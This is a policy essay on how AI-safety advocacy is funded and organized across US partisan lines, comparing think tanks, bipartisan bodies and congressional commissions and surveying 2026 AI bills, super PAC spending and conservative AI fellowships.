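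Conservative outlets made the story partisan. The Daily Caller News Foundation repeated Politico's findings and called Open Philanthropy a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* presented Horizon as a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear an AI catastrophe. The article linked fellows to controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and introduced a bill on chip exports. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

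The same article provides evidence against a partisan reading. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited fellows too. Banks still had a Horizon fellow about two years after the Politico investigation, so the publicity had not deterred every Republican. But offices don't pay these fellows' salaries, and may accept the help without fully trusting its source.

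Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum, as do our many donors." The claim about donors is hard to check. This table uses figures from Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings.

| Source of money | Amount, 2022–2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation | $11.8 million | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
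| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 21% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | 11% |
| All others | $0.9 million | 3% |

The second, third and fourth sources on this list manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give to charity without their names appearing in such filings. More than half of Horizon's recorded money came through these three sources. Some of it may have come from conservatives, or from Moskovitz, but it's impossible to tell from the filings.

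### Are the bipartisan AI campaigns manufactured?

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made the broadest version of the charge in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors who had spent more than $1 billion. He cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. That gap could have many causes besides donations.

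Open Philanthropy answered that it supports nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, countered Sacks with a better point, that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the extinction risks the donors emphasize.

In 2026 critics on the right turned their attention to groups that worked with conservatives. An April article in the Washington Examiner looked at Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which had hired lobbyists in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah to support Republican-sponsored bills. Public records showed that the two groups used the same law firm in Nebraska and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there in under three months. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to a Republican legislator's campaign days before he introduced a bill that Encode supported.

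Encode said it is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project, whose leader spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, said much of the interest came from legislators. The sequence of events fits either account, since a legislator who already wanted a bill would also look for outside help.

Encode's *Donate* page supports part of the Examiner's description. Encode's funders include the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but no well-known conservative foundation. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of leading AI companies, but accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees. The Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors.

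The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls Humans First, a self-described nonpartisan campaign, a "fake grassroots movement." It reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First, and that the center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Joe Allen, a co-founder of Humans First, is a close associate of former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 political and civic leaders at a conference in New Orleans. Bannon, broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AFL-CIO labor federation signed the resulting declaration.

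If these details are right, Humans First should not present itself as a campaign started by ordinary citizens. But The Dossier shows only that Coefficient Giving paid the founders' employer, not that it paid for the campaign. The article quotes no reply from Humans First and cites no bill to support its claim that the real aim is censorship. It also accepts that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine and says the organizers "didn't build these views." This makes the alliance look more like Right on Crime, in which outside money helped people promote something they already believed.

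The largest figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group. Donors have promised but not yet given $37.8 billion of the $43 billion. The report attributes $3.9 billion in past grants to Coefficient Giving, but that figure is a poor measure of spending on AI because Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animal welfare.

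Its more damaging claim is that Moskovitz has given $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* cites a Financial Times report that he gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024. Even a scrupulously neutral grantee may have to explain these donations to a Republican senator.

By the fall of 2026, the same suspicion extended to technical experts. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) accused effective altruists of a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. In *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, Rasley targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He objected both to its ties to effective altruism and to its staff's supposed views on open borders and pronouns, so finding METR a new donor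 would not satisfy him.

Supporters of AI regulation make similar accusations. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found that more than a dozen conservative influencers had posted suspiciously similar attacks on a bill to keep advanced chips from China. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reported that Digital First, a self-described nonprofit favoring light regulation, did not legally exist and appeared to be a funding channel for a Republican consulting firm.

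### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

An advocacy group that discloses its donors can't fairly be accused of hiding them, but critics can still call the donors liberal and the group partisan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which calls itself bipartisan, names Coefficient Giving and the Omidyar Network among its supporters in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Open Philanthropy separately recorded a $3 million grant to the group over two years.

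Secrecy about funding also alienates some of a group's allies. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more transparent, for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. Public First Action's main industry-backed opponent disclosed all the donors to its super PAC. Pew's experience suggests that a funder can stay in the background for years, but too many people already search AI groups' tax filings for those groups to count on that.

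Having several donors protects a group's budget, as the biodefense panel found when industry money ran short. There is less evidence that it protects its reputation. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, yet Politico treated Open Philanthropy's $15.5 million in grants to RAND in 2023 as evidence of influence. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) instead treats RAND as suspect because more than half its money comes from the federal government.

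Donors from within the group have the best record, because Dunn and Faison both funded organizations that Republicans trusted. This evidence is limited, since both organizations also hired conservatives and argued in conservative terms, which may explain the trust. Such donors also have their own priorities, and Faison's left out most wind and solar power.

Sending existing donors' money to conservative groups is a weaker substitute. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) recommends funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk and argues that a popular issue can survive partisan support. But the Daily Signal has already attacked a right-of-center think tank for accepting $976,000 from Coefficient Giving and $350,000 from the Hewlett Foundation, even though the think tank belongs to the State Policy Network, the same conservative network as the Texas Public Policy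 Foundation.

The next donors may be even harder to defend. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that much of the expected money depends on AI companies going public. Critics on the left could then say that the industry is paying for its own regulators, and critics on the right could say that Democratic technology millionaires are paying for them.

Limits on donor control are hard for outsiders to verify. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy has funded almost entirely, says in its *Funding Policy* that policymakers' questions and its own staff determine its research. That may well be true, but a skeptic has to take it on trust. Public disagreement with the donor is more convincing evidence of independence. According to the Examiner's article, some Horizon fellows have published essays that criticize apocalyptic arguments about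 AI and oppose heavy regulation. A wary Republican office could read those essays before accepting a fellow.

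## Is it better to build inside an ideological institution or to found a bipartisan one?

Ideological institutions have the better record of developing new experts, because some have hired people early in their careers and given them years to learn a subject. Bipartisan bodies have mostly recruited people who were already established elsewhere, and are better at getting them to agree in public. A commission created by Congress has the shortest route to new laws, but may have to close on a fixed date. These conclusions rest on a handful of organizations that differed in many ways besides their form.

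### The case for each

A project inside a trusted institution starts with that institution's reputation. When Marc Levin began working on prisons, Texas legislators already knew his employer as a conservative think tank, and its sister organizations gave him an audience in other states. The institution also provides a salary, colleagues and perhaps another job when the project ends. A young conservative can spend five years there working on an unfashionable subject without seeming to have changed sides.

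The drawback is that the host's leaders decide which conclusions are acceptable. *The Alternative to Ideology* (Taylor, 2018) describes how this worked at the Cato Institute, where Taylor had spent years on climate policy. In 2007 a colleague, David Schoenbrod, suggested a carbon tax in the Wall Street Journal, with Cato in his byline. By Taylor's account, the article infuriated Cato's managers, Schoenbrod resigned, and nobody at Cato could advocate a carbon tax after that. Taylor thought libertarians could take either side of many factual disputes without giving up any principle, but risked losing their jobs if they crossed the party line. He had rejected libertarianism by the time he wrote this, and his former managers might tell the story differently.

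A standalone bipartisan body has no such line to enforce and can hire from both camps. But neither camp has much reason to defend it or to treat its staff as their own. Taylor saw a similar problem among moderates, who are harder to organize than people with a cause because they share little except a distrust of ideology. A standalone body also still needs donors, so it may just end up depending on a foundation instead of a host institution.

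### R Street left its host and stayed conservative

In the spring of 2012 the Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that questions whether man-made warming is a crisis, put up a billboard with a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. The caption read, "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" Heartland took it down within 24 hours and canceled others that would have shown Osama bin Laden, Charles Manson and Fidel Castro.

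Heartland's Washington office worked mainly on insurance and took money from insurers, whose business depends on taking risks seriously. Companies including State Farm and Allied World reportedly withdrew their support. Eli Lehrer, who ran the office's insurance team, told Insurance Journal (2012) that the "extremely ill-advised" campaign had made it impossible for him to stay. All but one of his team left with him, and they opened the R Street Institute on June 1.

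The Washington Examiner's *R Street Institute promotes quirky 'conservative conservationism'* reports that Heartland had not warned its Washington staff about the billboard, that the staff resigned without rancor, and that Heartland urged their donors to follow them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that R Street started with five employees and $700,000 in annual revenue.

Lehrer's team had already worked with environmental, consumer and tax groups while it belonged to Heartland, so it didn't have to leave to cooperate across ideological lines. It left because Heartland's behavior on another subject had driven away the team's donors. A project can therefore lose its standing because of a decision its host made without it.

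R Street remained conservative after the split rather than becoming bipartisan. Lehrer called it "a conservative free market organization with a pragmatic bent" and said it would work with anybody who shared at least some of its values. It kept an identity that Republicans recognized and gained control over what appeared under its name. Thirteen years later, a reader complained in a letter to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Recent Profile of Eli Lehrer Fails to Provide Appropriate Context* (2025), that Lehrer was too dismissive of concerns about President Trump. One letter proves little, but people don't usually make that complaint about someone who has left the right.

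This exit would be hard for other projects to copy. Lehrer had a complete team, a specialty with paying supporters, and donors with a business reason to follow. An analyst working alone on a subject that interests only one foundation would have none of these.

### Niskanen left the movement as well

Taylor and other former Cato staff launched the Niskanen Center in January 2015 and named it after William Niskanen, an economic adviser to Ronald Reagan. They called themselves libertarians and hoped to broaden the term to include concerns such as social justice. Taylor also made a conservative case for a carbon tax, and InfluenceWatch reports that the center helped Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican, introduce his carbon tax bill.

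By October 2018 Taylor had given up on the libertarian project and was urging readers to abandon ideology for moderation. That December the Niskanen Center held a conference on the center-right after Trump, with Maryland's Republican governor, Larry Hogan, and prominent Trump critics (Niskanen Center 2019). *Little-known DC think tank becomes brain trust of 'Never Trumpism'* (Drucker 2019) described the center as positioning itself as an intellectual home for Republicans who opposed the president.

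Many on the right no longer considered the center one of theirs. Oren Cass, a scholar at the conservative Manhattan Institute, asked in Roll Call how its policy vision differed from the Obama administration's. Others told the newspaper that the center's ideas belonged to the right wing of the Democratic Party. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, calls the center "nominally libertarian" and points to its ties with center-left environmental groups.

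The founders of both R Street and Niskanen had fallen out with their host institutions, at least partly over climate change. R Street kept the conservative label and Niskanen gave up its libertarian one, which suggests that a group loses less conservative support by leaving an institution than by leaving a movement. But Niskanen also promoted a carbon tax and openly opposed a Republican president, either of which could have lost it conservative support under any label. Its new position may have won it support among Democrats and moderate Republicans, but working there presumably hurt an analyst's chances of serving in a Trump administration.

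### Marc Levin brought his reputation with him

The Council on Criminal Justice opened in March 2019 as a nonpartisan think tank whose members join by invitation. Levin became its chief policy counsel in January 2021, about 15 years after he started the Texas foundation's crime program. In announcing the hire, the Council described him as an intellectual leader of the center-right movement for a fairer justice system (Council on Criminal Justice, 2021). It evidently hired him for his standing among conservatives as well as his knowledge of prisons.

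The Council similarly recruited from the other side of the political spectrum, announcing at the same time a senior post for Khalil Cumberbatch, a formerly imprisoned advocate who had been chief strategist of a New York reform group. Its members also include Matthew Cavedon, who directs the Cato Institute's criminal justice project.

Levin's new employer probably made it easier for him to help negotiate the principles that 14 groups on the left and right endorsed in 2025, because the ACLU might have been slower to accept a text from the Texas Public Policy Foundation. But if he had started at a bipartisan council, conservatives would have had less reason to see him as theirs, and he would have had less to offer the Council. The Council also employs junior staff, and promoted a policy associate in the same announcement. It is too young for anyone to know whether people who begin there can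 earn the trust that Levin brought with him.

Levin also stayed on as a consultant to Right on Crime, so conservatives could still reach him through an organization they knew.

### Who has housed the biodefense commission?

The biodefense commission has always relied on other organizations to house it or handle its money.

| Date | Organization | Role | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Hudson Institute and the Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies | Co-sponsors | Hudson thought the government was neglecting bioterrorism |
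| August 2016 | Potomac Institute for Policy Studies | Channel for a $1.3 million Open Philanthropy grant | None |
| 2022 and 2024 | Hudson Institute | Fiscal sponsor | None |
| Undated, but 2020 or later | New Venture Fund | Fiscal sponsor | None |
| September 2025 | Atlantic Council | Host | A global platform and network |

The project had conservative origins. The Hudson Institute co-hosted the panel's first meeting (Hudson Institute, 2014), and its president, Kenneth Weinstein, later said the idea of a national commission on bioterrorism had come from Hudson. Two of the panel's expert advisers, Lewis Libby and Tevi Troy, also held Hudson posts, according to the institute.

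New Venture Fund has a very different reputation. It supports more than 120 projects, according to Ballotpedia's *New Venture Fund*, and WordDisk's *New Venture Fund* describes it as a sponsor of left-leaning causes in a network that advises liberal donors. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Support Us* tells donors that the fund will issue their tax receipts. That page mentions COVID-19, so it dates from 2020 or later. The commission still thanked Hudson as its fiscal sponsor in a 2024 report, so the switch most likely came between that report and the move to the Atlantic Council. But the commission's list of donors still names Hudson, so at least one of its web pages is out of date.

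The reasons for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's latest move, to the Atlantic Council, are clearer. Donna Shalala, the commission's Democratic co-chair, said the council's network would help it expand its work abroad, and an Atlantic Council vice president wanted to add biological threats to the dangers his center studied. The commission did not say why it was leaving its previous arrangement.

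Asha George and her staff moved with the commission, the co-chairs stayed, and Open Philanthropy kept funding it. Losing that funder would probably have endangered the commission more than losing any of its hosts. Hudson's name may have mattered most at the start, when the commission had no record of its own and a conservative sponsor could reassure Republicans.

### What a commission created by Congress can do

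The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) has a better guarantee of party balance than any private group. Congress created it in the defense law for 2022 to recommend how the United States should develop and protect biotechnology. The text of the law, in NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), divides 12 appointments as follows:

- The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee choose two people each, one from Congress and one from outside. This fills eight seats.
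- The speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader and the two minority leaders choose one person each.

Each of these officials has a counterpart in the other party, so each party gets six seats no matter who controls Congress. The two committee chairs jointly pick the commission's chair, and the two senior minority members pick the vice chair. The outsiders must be recognized experts.

The law also protects members from pressure. A congressional leader can remove an appointee only for cause and with the agreement of three-quarters of the members. The commission may accept donated goods and services but not money, so critics can't attribute its conclusions to a foundation's grants. Members can still have private interests. The first chair, Jason Kelly, ran the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

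The law allowed 45 days for appointments, but congressional leaders announced the last four members and the chair nine months after the first eight, Inside Defense reported. The law also called for a final report within two years of the commission's start, but the report took more than three.

Lawmakers have since acted quickly on the commission's recommendations. Its April 2025 report made 49 of them, including at least $15 billion in spending over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). By the commission's own count in NSCEB (2026), provisions signed into law by August 2026 reflected 25 of the recommendations at least in part.

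One reason is that four of its members sit in Congress, two from each party, and can introduce its proposals themselves, as they did the day after the report came out. The biodefense commission has to persuade a sitting member first, and by its own count the government had completed very few of its 2015 proposals five years later. The two records aren't directly comparable, because the biodefense count covers only finished work, while the other includes provisions that may only partly match a recommendation. Biotechnology also has the advantage that both parties want to compete with China.

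The commission's authority expires on December 31, 2026. Its executive director, Caitlin Frazer, told supporters that the deadline had made the staff feel more urgency, and asked each partner organization to plan one new action for 2027. The commission will leave behind its laws and a guide to what has worked in different states. A bipartisan House caucus on biotechnology, which one of the commissioners co-founded, had 62 members by June.

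None of these will employ the commission's staff, who will have to take what they know to agencies, congressional offices or companies, or start a nonprofit, as the leaders of the WMD commission did.

### Comparing the forms

This table compares the three forms, based on how these organizations have worked in practice.

| | Project inside an ideological institution | Standalone bipartisan body | Commission created by Congress |
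|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it can recruit | People building careers on one side, including beginners | People with reputations on either side | Members of Congress and experts whom party leaders accept |
| Whom it persuades most easily | Officials and activists on that side | Officials who want an agreement both parties can defend | The committees that created it |
| Who can shut it down | The host's leaders or donors | Its board or main funder | Congress, through an end date or a new law |
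| What remains afterwards | Analysts with standing in their movement | Contacts between the camps and shared proposals | Laws, reports and allies in Congress |

The biodefense commission falls between the first two columns because it has bipartisan leadership but is hosted by other organizations. This made it easier to start and to move, but it also gave critics more organizations to investigate.

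### Using several forms without creating fronts

A cause can use more than one kind of organization. Institutions on the left and right could each train analysts, a bipartisan body could bring them together, and a temporary commission could turn their agreements into bills. Criminal justice reform had much of this arrangement. Right on Crime gave Levin his standing, the Council gave him a place to negotiate, and Pew paid for both neutral analysis and conservative advocacy.

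Partners who coordinate closely risk looking like fronts, groups that claim to be independent while someone else controls them. Sharing money makes them easy to accuse. If New Venture Fund handled donations for a conservative AI project, a critic could truthfully report that a fund known for liberal causes was receiving the project's money, even if the fund had no say in the project's views. Sharing staff can raise the same suspicion. The Council announced Levin's continuing work for Right on Crime when it hired him, so there was no hidden tie for a hostile reporter to uncover.

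Unlike disclosure, public disagreement can show that a partner is free to disagree. The ACLU and FreedomWorks took opposite sides on the first version of the First Step Act, so when the ACLU later supported a different version, few people could have believed that either group was taking orders from the other.

Being able to leave is another sign of independence. Lehrer's team could leave Heartland because it had its own donors and a specialty that didn't depend on its host. A conservative group that gets its whole budget from a coalition's main funder would find it much harder to leave, even if it had its own name, office and board.

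## What has been tried so far to build AI risk expertise on both sides?

Two think tanks on the right run short AI courses for people who already work in policy, and a third has set up an AI team. These efforts are the most likely to produce experts whom Republicans trust, but they are new and seem to spend little time on severe risks. Much more money has gone into advertisements and elections. That spending can win endorsements and votes without teaching anyone the subject. The parties in Congress increasingly disagree about AI, although their voters share many of the same worries.

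### Do voters disagree as much as their politicians?

Voters in both parties worry about the pace of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while a little under half said the same about competing with China. Few people thought either party was better at handling AI, so neither yet has a clear advantage on the issue.

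Members of Congress are more divided. In mid-2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, classified 256 of them by their public statements and the bills they proposed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent took the opposite view. Yet in 2024, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats on a House task force agreed on 85 recommendations.

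Mathur acknowledged that the method was subjective, and the method may exaggerate disagreement about risk. One senator was classed as positive partly because of an article about building AI infrastructure faster, but someone can support faster construction and still want the government to test models for dangerous abilities. About a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group after Mathur asked members whether the label was right. No Republican Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation. The parties' positions on AI therefore look less fixed than their positions on climate change.

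### Four camps on the right

Conservatives are still arguing among themselves about AI. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) described four camps competing for President Trump's attention.

| Camp | Prominent voices | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Technology investors and their allies | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks | Rules that would slow AI companies down |
| Populists | Steve Bannon, Joe Allen | Lost jobs and the power of technology companies |
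| Religious and pro-family conservatives | Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation | Children, family life and human dignity |
| Security hawks | Senator Josh Hawley | Chinese access to American chips and AI |

The camps overlap, and Hawley could also be counted among the populists. Tim Estes, whose company works on AI for children, told Mitchell that the last three camps made up more than 80 percent of Trump's base, but he cited no poll. The investors had allies working inside the White House.

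Even the camps that want tougher rules often focus on problems other than severe harm. Writing rules to stop chatbots from encouraging teenagers to kill themselves is valuable work, but it doesn't prepare a lawyer to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Counting every conservative who supports "AI safety" would therefore overstate the number of AI risk experts on the right.

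In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Trump replied that AI risk was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Nicastro, 2026, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*). Nicastro added that the president's allies were experimenting with blaming effective altruism for any doubts about AI. Both were discouraging signals from the party to young Republicans thinking of specializing in AI risk.

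### A voluntary accord and three bills

Two weeks later, Trump nevertheless asked AI companies to accept some checks. On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

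The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start." The White House has since set a December 31 deadline for hiring the auditors. This could create work for AI risk specialists under a Republican president, but they would work for companies rather than advise the government.

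Binding rules have much less Republican support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on advanced AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | How it would check models | Republican backing on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, with binding safety standards | Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah |
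| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers, with federal approval before release | None |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers, without binding federal standards | None formally |

An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte of California. That draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is still discussing it with its sponsor, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill may have lost his support because of this change, since many Republicans want a single set of national rules.

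Maloy gave reasons that a conservative could easily defend. She said that companies should show they have "done their homework" and that the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Five months earlier, a political action committee (PAC) that wants AI safeguards spent nearly $880,000 in one week on advertisements supporting Maloy in a contested primary (Deseret News, 2026). The PAC may have been rewarding views she already held, but its spending also showed other Republicans that someone would help protect them.

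*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill in September. Yet in December, Hashim and colleagues counted the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill among the three. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a new caucus, which is another sign of interest, but joining a caucus is easy, as the Conservative Climate Caucus showed.

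### Campaigns that gather advocates

The PAC that helped Maloy belongs to the network around Public First Action, the best-funded campaign for AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded Public First Action. By June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It works with one PAC that supports Republicans, one that supports Democrats and one that supports both.

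In July the group announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives. The project began with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. None of them is a moderate, and Cotton led the opposition to the First Step Act, so he can credibly tell conservatives that a cause is safe to support.

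Donalds is a less convincing example. Leading the Future, the main super PAC network favoring light regulation, was putting $5 million behind his campaign for governor of Florida, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). If both sides can praise the same politician, his appearance in an advertisement is weak evidence of how he would vote on a difficult bill.

Another coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, includes the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project. Its chief executive accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty," according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). The coalition planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying, advertising and public education. But Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, classed it as a pro-AI group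 allied with Leading the Future. That is hard to reconcile with the coalition's statements at its launch, and shows how difficult it can be to tell which side a group is on.

Humans First has tried to organize conservatives outside Washington. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Tea Party figure, and it has held protests against data centers. Conservative outlets have disavowed the group, and a source told Axios that nobody in it had any access to the White House. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* includes the group's reply that it has always been loyal to Trump. Kremer's conservative record evidently did not protect the group from the suspicions about its backers. Its protests are also more about local building projects than dangerous models, so they would be an odd place to look for technical advisers.

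The Alliance for Secure AI has a similar leader in Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist and former Tea Party organizer. The group warns the public and the press about the dangers of advanced AI. This can make the subject more familiar to conservatives, but it does not train people to draft laws or evaluate models.

On September 15, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute organized. Both men wanted more human control over AI and attacked the power of technology companies. But Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI entirely, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026).

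The two speakers therefore had no shared measure on China, much like the left-wing and right-wing opponents of the Common Core. The assembly may still have been useful if audience members met people they could work with, as happened at the retreats on Pentagon spending.

### What the election money bought

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million in the 2026 elections by the count Gage used, while *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million. Of the $72.3 million, groups that want safeguards spent $44.4 million, and technology investors and their allies spent $27.9 million.

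Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. These results are weak evidence about how voters judged AI policy, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. But a network designed to support both parties will now have more new allies among Democrats than among Republicans.

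The largest fight took place in a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the district was going to get a representative who supported safeguards either way. The roughly $23 million the two groups spent could have funded many fellowships instead.

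Two newer PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked Republicans, and all of their targets lost. Gage describes their wider aim as making Democrats the party that stands up to AI money. This may be good electoral strategy, but it could give Republicans another reason to treat AI risk as a Democratic cause.

### Researchers who made the case themselves

Some AI safety researchers have approached conservatives without going through a campaign. Shortly after the 2024 election, staff at the technology company AE Studio published *Making a conservative case for alignment* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The post described arguments the company had been presenting to Republican lawmakers, including that preventing AI from disempowering humanity is conservative in the most basic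 sense. It also reported that more than 98 percent of the effective altruists and alignment researchers in the company's survey did not identify as conservative.

The survey suggests why conservatives might have trouble finding specialists who share their outlook, though it did not sample policy experts. The post mainly reached the researchers, whose comments could help the company improve its arguments but could hardly show whether Republicans found those arguments persuasive.

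In September 2025, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke about AI risk at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right. He argued that the people building advanced AI shared very few of his audience's values. Many national conservatives already distrusted technology companies, which made the conference a promising place for this argument. It also meant that a friendly reception there would not show that he could persuade Republicans who admire those companies.

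The wider reception on the right has been mixed. A year after Miller's talk, Bannon was sharing a stage with AI safety advocates, but the president was calling the risk a hoax. Miller's long involvement with effective altruism could also make him easier for Trump's allies to dismiss. Neither the post nor the speech came with a job or course for conservatives who were persuaded and wanted to act.

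### What the fellowships teach

A few programs offer a course. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* had 20 places in the summer of 2026. It is now called the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, using Trump's preferred term, but is still for conservative policy professionals. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* is a shorter program for congressional staff, which ran for the second time in 2026.

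| | Foundation for American Innovation | R Street |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Conservatives in government, think tanks and technology companies, plus some beginners | House and Senate policy staff |
| Selection | Applicants show good judgment, a strong record and a link to their work | Staff submit a statement of interest |
| Time | Eight weeks at two to three hours a week, plus a weekend retreat | Six Thursday evenings of two hours each |
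| Content | How AI works, defense, energy, China, jobs, and children and families | How AI works, regulation, cybersecurity, elections, energy and health |
| Written work | A short policy memo or project, with a mentor | None listed |

Both programs are easy to combine with a job, and neither requires technical knowledge. The Foundation for American Innovation also covers meals and offers a $1,500 stipend. But R Street's course lasts 12 hours, including time for drinks and networking, and the Foundation's takes roughly 16 to 24 hours, plus a retreat. This is enough to help a legislative aide ask better questions, but not to make someone an expert. ClearPath's energy fellows, by comparison, spend a year in a congressional office.

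The published topics also include little on severe risks. Sessions on defense or cybersecurity may cover them, but the Foundation for American Innovation's only session with "safety" in its title is about children and the family. R Street teaches AI policy through what it calls a "market-oriented lens." Participants may well come away more skeptical of regulation, but they can still be experts. A balanced pool of experts has to include people who understand the risks and disagree about what government should do.

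The Foundation for American Innovation names 38 fellows from its first two groups. Fifteen worked in Congress, 11 at think tanks or advocacy groups, and six in the White House or federal agencies. Their employers included Hawley, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Heritage Foundation. One fellow, Aiden Buzzetti, leads the Bull Moose Project, the group that attacked the donors behind AI safety. His admission suggests that the program doesn't select only those donors' allies.

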